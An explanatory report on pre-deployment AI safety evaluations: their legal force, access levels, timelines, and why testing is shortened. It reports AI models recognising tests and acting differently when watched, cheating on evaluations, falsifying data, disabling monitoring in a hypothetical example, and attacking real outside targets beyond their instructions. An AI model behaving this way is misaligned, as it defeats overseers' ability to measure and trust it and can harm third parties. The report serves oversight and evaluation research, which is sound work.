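# Pre-deployment AI evaluations: whether they are binding, and why they are postponed

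## What is a pre-deployment evaluation, and what would make it binding?

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an artificial intelligence model before its developer releases it to users. Testers give the model questions, tasks or staged situations and study what it does. They want to know whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives people or exceeds its instructions, and whether its safeguards hold. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their own models and also invite outside organisations and government institutes to run some of the tests. Developers usually publish the results when they release the model, in a report on its tests and safeguards called a system card.

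Most evaluations that experts recommend are binding only if a separate promise, contract or law makes them so. Even then, the developer often has to do no more than run a test or publish something about it. As of early December 2026, few rules anywhere let an evaluator stop a release, and the company that built a model nearly always decides whether to launch it.

### What evaluators test, and who they are

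A dangerous-capability evaluation measures the most harmful things a model can do. Testers often need a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses a request doesn't reveal whether it could have carried it out. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside teams in cybersecurity and biosecurity tested early versions of GPT-5 with and without safeguards. Biologists also tried their own scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, one that answers any request, and judged how far its guidance would help a motivated novice.

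An evaluation of behaviour looks at what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. The model may lie, pursue something other than its task, or underperform on purpose when it detects a test. Several outside teams looked for such behaviour in GPT-5's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. But OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, warned that models now recognise testing so well that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate them in contexts where the models believe nobody is watching.

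To test a model's safeguards, specialists called red-teamers try to get past its refusals and filters with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning. Testing safeguards is no substitute for testing abilities, or the reverse, because a model can have a dangerous ability and sound safeguards, or a modest ability and hardly any safeguards.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "evaluation" as any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation running it, and "verification" as checking whether a particular claim is true. "Assessment" covers either. An audit is an outside assessment that does both, with deep access to non-public information, and it covers areas such as the company's information security and how it makes safety decisions. The paper concludes that auditing of this kind did not yet exist at the end of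 2025. Outside assessors mostly tested models and seldom looked at the organisation. One of the closest examples was a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

These distinctions matter when writing rules, because a law that requires "an evaluation" without specifying the kind might let a developer comply by running refusal tests and never measure what the model can do with its safeguards off. An audit might likewise confirm that staff followed every step of a policy without establishing whether the model could help design a pathogen. A loose precedent is New York City's 2021 law mandating audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* judges that the city apparently wrote the law too narrowly to change employers' behavior much.

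Developers do most of the testing themselves. Kumari reported this in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* in November 2026, after a year of calls for independent checks. One advocate estimated to NPR that there were only a few dozen third-party evaluation organisations worldwide. Brundage and colleagues found that most of these organisations get the same access as an ordinary user, and only a few see a model early.

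Governments have evaluators too. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, a centre in the US Commerce Department that was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026. Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives the network's purpose as building internationally recognised ways to measure advanced AI, which is very different from licensing it.

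### Four obligations

People who argue over whether evaluations are mandatory often have different duties in mind. A developer may have a duty to run a test, or to let outsiders run it by giving them access, information and time. It may also have a duty to wait for the report before release. The most demanding duty is to act on the findings, since the developer's next step then depends on what the evaluator found.

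Heron is an invented model that its developer plans to release on 18 March. In the first week of March, the developer's staff test Heron for biological and cyber risks. On the 8th, an outside evaluator gets access for five working days. On the 12th, the evaluator reports in a preliminary note that Heron completed several steps of a network intrusion that the previous model could not. The evaluator advises delaying the release by two weeks so that it can finish testing and the developer can tighten its filters. The full report will be ready on the 26th. The developer acknowledges the note but releases Heron on the 18th as planned.

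The company has run the tests, and it can truthfully state in the system card that independent experts examined Heron before release. A reader might well take this for approval, but the company neither waited for the report nor followed the advice. Whether it broke the law or its own word depends on whether a rule or promise required it to do either.

Developers' own descriptions of outside testing leave the deployment decision with the developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate" to confirm their findings, add independent methods or supply expertise they lack. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the results as additional evidence.

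### Where an obligation can come from

A recommendation has the least force because nobody can enforce it. An evaluator whose advice is ignored can only complain in public, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent even that. Still, developers have acted on advice they were free to ignore. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it asked outside assessors to review its method for estimating how dangerous the model might become if a malicious user retrained it. OpenAI changed the method in response to some of their points and published its reasons for rejecting others. According to Brundage and colleagues, UK AISI and CAISI have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also credits the two institutes with concrete improvements to OpenAI's systems, though that is the company's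 own account.

A company can also make a public pledge about safety. Frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which developers set out which risks they test for and how they will respond, are pledges of this kind. So is the document that executives of six companies signed at the White House in late September 2026. NPR reports that it commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The steps are voluntary. Customers, employees and journalists can press a company that breaks such a pledge. A consumer-protection agency or a group of investors might sue if the pledge misled people, but the case would concern the deception, and a penalty would not get the missing test done. A company can also avoid much of this legal risk by announcing in good time that its policy has changed.

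Contracts are more binding, but in practice they mostly bind the evaluator. Ordinarily only the parties can enforce a contract, by suing for damages or, less often, by asking a court to order performance. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, which require the assessor to keep what it learns secret and get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Confidential information includes the outputs of an unreleased model, the assessor's own findings from it, and the terms of the agreement. An evaluator who discovered something alarming a week before launch would therefore need OpenAI's permission to publish it while it might still affect the launch. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, points to reports it has cleared, and says that no payment depends on the results. The excerpts do not oblige OpenAI to wait for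 a report or follow it, though the full agreements may contain more.

Even a term in the evaluator's favour can be hard to enforce. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release. It received four, NPR reports, and had already reduced the scope of its work. An evaluator in that position could in principle claim a breach, if the agreed period was a term of its contract. But evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access to the next model, as Brundage and colleagues point out, and a lawsuit would put that access at risk. Buyers have more leverage. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, so that a developer who skipped the audit would lose the sale.

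A regulator or an attorney general can enforce a statutory duty without being party to an agreement, usually through fines and orders to comply. The leading example is the European Union's AI Act, which puts duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to meet them. A company that signs the Code commits to a full risk assessment, at a minimum before it places a model on the market. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add protections and assess again. The Code therefore covers running the test, waiting for the assessment and acting on it, but the company decides what risk is acceptable. The Code also calls for each signatory to describe whether governments and other outsiders influence its decision to proceed, apart from the results of external evaluations, but it seems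 to allow a signatory to answer that they have no influence.

The AI Act requires testing, but the general commitment to use outside evaluators is in the Code, which its own chairs call a voluntary tool in a statement on a website of the Future of Life Institute. This is consistent with NPR's statement that no law mandates third-party evaluation and that the AI Act merely recommends it. Companies that sign the Code must bring in independent evaluators, with two exceptions that the institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) sets out: the model is already proven comparably safe, or the company cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. A company may decline to sign and try to show compliance some other way, and signing does not conclusively prove compliance either.

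American rules require less. New York's RAISE Act imposes disclosure duties. From January 2027, large developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 provides for classified benchmarking, which the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* criticizes for having no outside validation.

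A release gate has the most force because a developer may not release a model until someone has completed a stated test or a stated body has agreed, so a slow evaluator delays the release. The gatekeeper enforces the rule by withholding consent, and releasing without it is unlawful whatever the model goes on to do. Under an ordinary duty, the developer can release first and argue with the regulator afterwards. Medicines in the United States go through a gate, since companies must put a drug through clinical trials before the Food and Drug Administration will approve it. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* contrasts this with AI, where the companies racing to ship products also decide whether those products are safe.

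For AI models, an evaluation that can stop a release is mostly still a proposal. The Center for Democracy and Technology lists a government body that would approve systems before release among the ideas circulating in 2026. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares several other proposals by who could stop a launch. OpenAI's blueprint would give government an advisory role. A proposal known as GAAIA would let attorneys general ask a court for an injunction, which could prevent a launch only if a judge granted it in time. Anthropic's framework would let government block or deter a model's deployment after a third party had found unacceptable risk. Fathom campaigns for independent verification bodies and has an interest in how the comparison comes out, but the proposals do differ, and even the developers disagree about whether an evaluator's finding should be able to hold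 back a model.

It is hard to say how many countries require anything like approval before an AI system is released. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. It found fairly stable arrangements for "risk mitigation, permission constraints, and deployment control capacity" in five countries, and for disclosure and record-keeping in ten. The first indicator is broad, and a country could score well on it without requiring approval for any release.

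### Three kinds of postponement

In this field, "delay" can refer to different events, which can have opposite effects. An evaluation is postponed when it happens later than someone recommended, often after the release. If Heron's developer had put off the cyber test until April but still launched in March, the results would have described a model that people were already using. Some testing is designed to happen late. New York's new state-run programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget, so it cannot examine an unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues found that developers frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access for a fresh assessment, so late results may also describe a version that is no longer in use.

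Postponing a release is close to the opposite of postponing an evaluation. The developer delays the launch so that testers can finish or engineers can fix the problems the tests found. If Heron's developer had taken the evaluator's advice, it would have delayed the launch by two weeks and left the evaluation's date unchanged. A duty to wait would delay releases in this way whenever testing overran.

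A legislature or regulator can postpone a legal duty to evaluate without delaying any test or launch. Developers may keep testing out of prudence or habit, and their contracts and pledges do not change. But until the new date, a company that dropped its cyber test would not breach the postponed law, even if its own published framework had promised the test.

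## How is an evaluation scheduled, and what is lost when it is shortened?

The outside evaluator in the Heron example had the model for five working days, but could spend only part of that time measuring what Heron can do. Its staff also had to get their tests working with an unfamiliar model, learn how to get its best performance, and read the records of what it had done. Those jobs don't get shorter when a developer cuts the access period, so evaluators lose mostly measuring time.

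### From the agreement to the published report

An evaluation begins with an agreement on which risks the evaluator will test for, which versions of the model it will receive, and what it may publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received the final checkpoint (a checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training) and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails. OpenAI also let METR read the raw chain of thought, gave it a guide to setting up OpenAI's agent software, and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire on risk. OpenAI's usual confidentiality and approval terms applied to METR's post about the results.

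Evaluators can build most of their tests before the model arrives. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes how the UK institute writes, reviews and approves its experiments and a draft of the report before it connects the model. The plan sets out how staff will score the answers and which people or older models they will compare the new model with. It leaves open the final prompts and tool settings because staff have to adjust those to each model.

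Once the checkpoint arrives, somebody has to debug the tests. An agent test gives the model tools and a simulated computer. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a 2025 post by AISI researchers, warns that this software leaves plenty of room for bugs. A wrong setting can make a capable model fail, and the score alone won't show why.

The next step is elicitation, or getting the model to perform as well as a determined user could make it. Evaluators try different prompts, connect the model to other software, get round its safeguards, or fine-tune it (train it further) on examples from the field under test. AISI uses separate tasks for elicitation and scoring, because practising on the scored tasks would exaggerate the model's ability.

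Evaluators then carry out the measured runs while other specialists attack the safeguards. Afterwards, staff read the transcripts to check that the successes and failures are genuine, and send their findings to the developer. The developer may dispute the findings, strengthen a filter or retrain the model before deciding whether to release it. The findings are usually published with the release or later.

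Many of these steps can overlap. Lawyers can negotiate access while researchers write tests and try them on models already on sale. When the checkpoint arrives, teams working on biology, cybersecurity and behaviour can test it at the same time. Within each team the order is harder to change, because nobody can measure a model's best performance before learning how to elicit it. The final safeguard tests have to wait for the filters and refusal training that will be used at release, and the last check of abilities needs a model very close to the released one. If the developer then changes the model in response to the findings, someone should test the new version, but a tight timetable leaves no time for that.

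In 2024 AISI was piloting three tiers of testing. Automated tests would take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming would take one to two weeks, and the most thorough expert work would take several weeks. Staff would move up a tier only if the quicker tests raised concerns, so a model that raised concerns at every stage could need more than a month. For comparison, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI tool and spot-checked, says METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 four weeks before the model's release in 2025.

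### What evaluators get to see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews what developers give outside evaluators. Most evaluators get "black-box" access, meaning they can send the model inputs and read its outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought, but can't look inside it. Developers tell them little about the model, often in a form they can't verify, and give them days rather than weeks to test it. The paper proposes three levels of access so that developers, evaluators and regulators can say more exactly what an evaluator received.

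| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Inputs and outputs, chain of thought, a helpful-only version, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, a description of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, grey-box | Also fine-tuning, the probability of each output, and the safety filters' responses | Also tool settings and detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days | Models with a significant jump in ability |
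| AL3, white-box | Also the model's internal calculations and full access to its filters | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

The 20 days come from the EU's Code of Practice, which treats at least that long as appropriate for most serious risks and testing methods. The Code also requires "appropriate" access without defining the term exactly. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 is the minimum that would comply, but they concede that the Code is open to interpretation and that they had only public information about current practice. They found no developer that appeared to have given outsiders more than 20 business days, and no case of outside evaluators testing a closed model with white-box access.

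They argue for wider access mainly because it would reduce false negatives, cases in which a model has a dangerous ability and the evaluator fails to find it. An evaluator with black-box access can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on which prompts the evaluator happens to think of. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses. If evaluators can see the probability of each output, they can estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without waiting for the model to produce it.

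Information from the developer also helps evaluators. A system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, may show that the model failed to answer because of an instruction, not because it didn't know the answer. The evaluator METR says in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made it more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 weren't misleading.

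According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses but can't design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. Longer access also reduces false alarms, because evaluators can rerun a test that gave a surprising result before they report it. Deeper access can partly make up for a short period, because evaluators who can see output probabilities need fewer samples for a precise estimate. But they need time to use what they receive, and a large set of internal reports is of little help if they have only a week. Black-box tests are also poor at finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, however much the developer discloses about the training data.

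Giving evaluators wider access creates security risks. An evaluator who can retrain a model and study its filters learns how to defeat them, and attackers could use that knowledge if it leaked. A skilled outsider can work out parts of the model's design from its output probabilities. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version in a real cyberattack, and any evaluator who works for several developers, even an honest one, might carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think companies can manage the risk with accounts that expire, on-site reading rooms, and interfaces through which outsiders run tests while the model stays on the developer's servers. These precautions take staff time, and a company may have few people who know how to set them up.

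A model can cause harm during an evaluation when the test conditions are realistic. In 2026, AISI ran a cyber evaluation with open internet access and the developers' filters switched off, to measure what a capable attacker could achieve. On 28 July its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. AISI later disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

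### Ways of saving time

Evaluators can start sooner if they accept an earlier checkpoint. In 2024 AISI was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would be available earlier and resemble the released model, though how to define the resemblance was an open question. Later training can add abilities or change how the model responds to a prompt, so evaluators need to retest the final version, at least briefly. A longer access period can make this problem worse, because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a model may change so much in the 20 business days before release that the evaluator's version no longer represents the released one.

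Automated tests can replace expert work. They are cheap and cover many subjects quickly, but AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone because they don't resemble how people use a model. Experts can follow up an odd answer and change their approach, but they are slow, and AISI says its red-teamers usually test each scenario only once. Dropping the automated tests would therefore leave large gaps too.

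Evaluators can also limit how long the model works on each task, usually by capping the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) found that models solved about 8% of its narrower cyber tasks only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. Tasks that take people longer also take models more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimated that leading models limited to 2.5 million tokens per task could complete, with 80% reliability, cyber tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. More tokens don't always help. On a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual limit.

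Evaluators lose much less if they stop repeating a test once its result has settled. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) describes a tool that does this. In AISI's trials, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% without affecting the scores. Those trials used public benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and writing. Testing for rare, dangerous behaviour is harder because a single success may be the whole finding, so the tool requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%.

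Results from an older model can replace some new tests. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on its earlier conclusion that further small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain serious risks. It judged that the new model was such an improvement and that no changes to its design, training incentives or permitted actions would affect those risks. METR still measured the new model's abilities. An evaluator who reused the conclusion without new measurements would depend almost entirely on the developer's account of what had changed. The risk of error grows if evaluators do this for several models in a row, because each one may be further from the last model tested in full.

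A developer can also avoid some preparation and security work by not providing a fine-tuned variant or the means to make one. The evaluator then can't tell whether a little extra training would restore an ability the model doesn't normally show. This matters most when customers can fine-tune the model or download its weights, since they could do the extra training that the evaluator couldn't.

Testing a model after release avoids delaying the launch. METR already tests some models without the developer's cooperation. But Charnock and colleagues note that the public version's safeguards can hide its full abilities and that usage limits may prevent enough runs for a reliable result. Most importantly, the evaluator can't warn anyone before users have the model. Evaluations can also follow a schedule that is independent of launches. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*,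 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed the risks over a fixed period from 16 February to 16 March.

### How many runs does it take to find a rare behaviour?

Suppose Heron's evaluator can run 20 tests at once and each run takes eight hours, which allows 60 runs a day. Suppose also that Heron tries to switch off its monitoring software in 1% of runs. The chance of seeing no attempt in a single run is 0.99, so the chance of seeing none in n runs is 0.99 to the power n.

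| Days of testing | Runs | Chance of missing a 1% behaviour | Chance of missing a 0.1% behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 55% | 94% |
| 2 | 120 | 30% | 89% |
| 5 | 300 | 5% | 74% |
| 20 | 1,200 | below 0.001% | 30% |

If bugs and elicitation take the first three of the five days, the evaluator has 120 runs left and a 30% chance of missing the behaviour. It could halve the length of each run to fit in twice as many, but would then miss anything Heron does only in the later hours of a long task.

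*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general formula, in which each input has its own probability of producing the behaviour. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where p₁ is the probability for the first input, p₂ for the second, and so on. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs has a 99.7% chance of not appearing in a 300-run test, but it would occur about ten times in a million uses.

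Running enough tests to match that scale is impossible, so Jones and colleagues tried to forecast the rare cases. They estimated how likely each test input was to produce a harmful output, even if it hadn't yet done so, and extrapolated from the riskiest inputs. When they used 900 inputs to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. The method is useful, but it assumes that test inputs resemble those in real use, and the misuse forecasts mostly concerned short answers about dangerous substances, not eight-hour runs by agents.

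The simple calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose that Heron always attacks its monitoring in one out of every hundred kinds of situation, and never in the rest. The overall rate is still 1%. But if the evaluator picks ten situations at random and runs each of them 30 times, the chance of missing the behaviour in all 300 runs is about 90%, because the repeats add almost nothing. In this case, the variety of situations tested matters more than the number of runs.

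The runs must also be representative of real use, which they are not if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose Heron recognises nine test runs in ten and behaves well in all of those. The observed rate of the behaviour falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of missing it after five days rises from 5% to 74%. If Heron recognises every test, the evaluator will miss the behaviour however long the evaluation lasts.

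### Why more days do not cure a bad test

Models can recognise some tests more easily than others, and *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure the difference. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments in which OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research altered a model's reasoning about its situation. The model behaved covertly more often when they suppressed this reasoning, and less often when they added reasoning about being in a test. This is good evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes the results.

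It doesn't yet seem possible to measure how often a model recognises tests and correct the calculation accordingly. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that models think about tests in several ways, with different effects on what they do, so an overall rate is a poor guide. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Forkast reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol voicing such awareness in 16% of samples, against 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5, but the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that Sol recognises tests less often.

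*The Evaluation Differential* separates three questions about a test's validity. One is construct validity, or whether the test measures the intended property. Business Standard reports an example from a paper Anthropic published on 13 November 2026, in which a model that refuses every question about suicide may score well on a test of refusals yet leave a person in distress without help. Running the test for another week would make the score more precise without making it more relevant.

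Ecological validity is how closely a test resembles real use. Anthropic's paper describes a user who presents a romance scam, little by little, as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, so a test of single questions could miss the scam every time. Anthropic recommends simulating whole conversations and failing the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

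Inference validity concerns which conclusions a result supports. If Heron never attacks its monitoring in 300 runs, the evaluator can conclude that the behaviour is probably rare under those test conditions, but not that Heron is safe.

Models can also spoil a test by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) defines this as reaching a goal by a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task, whether or not the model means to deceive. Every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some cyber tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI found that it could not reliably detect cheating by asking the models or reading their chain of thought, so its staff check transcripts by hand. This slows the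 results, and AISI fears that pressure to work faster will make proper checking difficult.

METR had the same trouble when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives estimates from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the highest figure counts those runs as successes. Leaving them out made the estimate too uncertain to use, and METR regarded none of the figures as robust. More runs of the same tasks would have narrowed the uncertainty around each figure but not shown which one to believe. To get a usable estimate, METR would have needed time to build tasks that the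 model couldn't cheat on.

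## Why do developers shorten or postpone evaluations?

When a model spoils a test, evaluators seldom get time to rebuild it, because by then the developer usually has a launch date. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's leaders set the date first, and testers had only the days between receiving the model and the launch. Competition probably explains why leaders choose such early dates, though much of the evidence for this comes from anonymous sources.

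### From GPT-4 to o3

People who complain about short evaluations usually compare them with the testing of GPT-4, which the Financial Times later said lasted six months before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. According to miclchen, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe the model in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but did not state how long they had access. The six months therefore seem to cover the whole testing campaign, so comparing them with the few days a single evaluator gets today exaggerates the decline.

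In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its catastrophic-risk tests for GPT-4o, released that May, into a single week to meet a date its leaders had set. The report relied on three people who spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. One of them said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, spoke anonymously on the company's behalf and confirmed that they took a week. He thought that was enough time but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed".

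The team had prepared for a rush. It started dry runs a few weeks before the launch and lined up human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews the results, that there would be little time to study them. In April the team's representative agreed on a fallback with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the team found anything alarming in the tests, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Under this plan, a bad result could have changed which model OpenAI launched, but not the launch date. Held said that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

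Outside red-teamers had longer with GPT-4o than the preparedness team did. They worked on successive versions from early March until late June, according to miclchen, so they continued for about six weeks after the launch. Some of that late work may have concerned multimedia features that OpenAI initially held back.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had recently had only days to evaluate its newest models. An Investing.com summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), says the report drew on eight people familiar with the matter. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says the newspaper also found that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older, weaker models to see how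 far someone could adapt them for misuse. A former technical employee objected that OpenAI was testing checkpoints of models and then developing those models further.

OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard required fine-tuning. Automation is a fair answer for tests made up of thousands of set questions, but a weaker one for expert red-teaming, and it doesn't address the complaint about fine-tuning.

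METR had longer than the "days" the Financial Times reported. It tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini for 15 days by OpenAI's count and three weeks by its own. Other testers may well have had less than a week, as the newspaper reported, but nobody has published a list of how much time each tester had.

Developers can also be late in publishing documentation. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing its model card, and xAI launched Grok 4 without a system card. A late card doesn't necessarily mean that testing was late, since the developer may have finished testing and been slow to write up the results. But customers have to decide whether to use the model without knowing whether testing was finished.

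### How long outside evaluators have had since

The table lists the testing times that evaluators or developers have published for some of the main models since late 2024. The figures up to GPT-5.5 come from miclchen's list. Apollo's time with GPT-6 Astra comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and SecureBio's comes from NPR.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
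| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week each |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
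| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| | | CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| | | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |
| | | SecureBio | 4 business days |

These windows haven't grown in 2026. Evaluators do different jobs, so the fairest comparison follows one evaluator from model to model. UK AISI went from eight days with Opus 4.5 to three working days with Opus 4.6. SecureBio had eight calendar days with GPT-5.5 and four business days with Astra. METR's windows lengthened between late 2024 and the summer of 2025, but even its three weeks with GPT-5 fell short of the Code of Practice's 20 business days. The figures aren't a fair sample of the industry, because many developers and evaluators never publish their testing times, and miclchen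 could include only those that did.

The time between a test and the release also matters, because that is when a developer can fix what the test found. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 on 9 April, two weeks before OpenAI published the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) on 23 April. METR delivered its preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before the release. UK AISI began eight days of testing on Opus 4.5 on 13 November, and Anthropic launched the model on 24 November. By then, any finding that called for more training would have been very hard to act on.

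Limited time restricted what Apollo could conclude about two models in 2026. It received a first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, twelve days before the release, but gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. Apollo did report results for Astra, but it had fast access to a checkpoint with a visible chain of thought for only two of its three days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. In 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest, Astra voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. Because of that awareness and the short window, Apollo believed that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

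UK AISI also had too little time with Astra. It couldn't complete its tests of whether Astra evades monitoring while working as an agent, and it said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It also gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so AISI began further experiments to find out whether it would behave this way in a real network. OpenAI published the system card and released the model while those experiments, the most important part of the evaluation, were still running.

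Delaying a release doesn't guarantee outside testers much time with a model. OpenAI had already delayed Astra in August over fears that hackers would use it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but the shortage of time still mainly affected outside testers, who were involved because they were independent. OpenAI's own testing was far larger than theirs. One part of its automated red-teaming used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours.

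A developer may also give an evaluator no time at all. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports, based on unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The institute had worked with Anthropic before and had run cyber tests on Claude Opus 5. Anthropic could still have tested Mythos 5.1 in-house or invited somebody else to test it.

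### Launch dates, rivals and other causes

Fixed launch dates are the best-supported reason for shortening or postponing evaluations. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team described the time pressure on GPT-4o's evaluation, so the evidence doesn't come only from the company's critics. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, made a similar complaint under his own name. In a podcast interview, he described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a product's shipping date.

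A fixed launch date cuts into testing more than other work because so much of testing comes last. Heron, for example, is due for launch on 18 March. If its developer planned to give the evaluator the final checkpoint on 1 March but training overran by a week, the evaluator would lose that entire week. The delay wouldn't affect the price list and announcement, which were ready in February. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants less testing, and it will happen again with the next model unless someone has the authority to move the launch.

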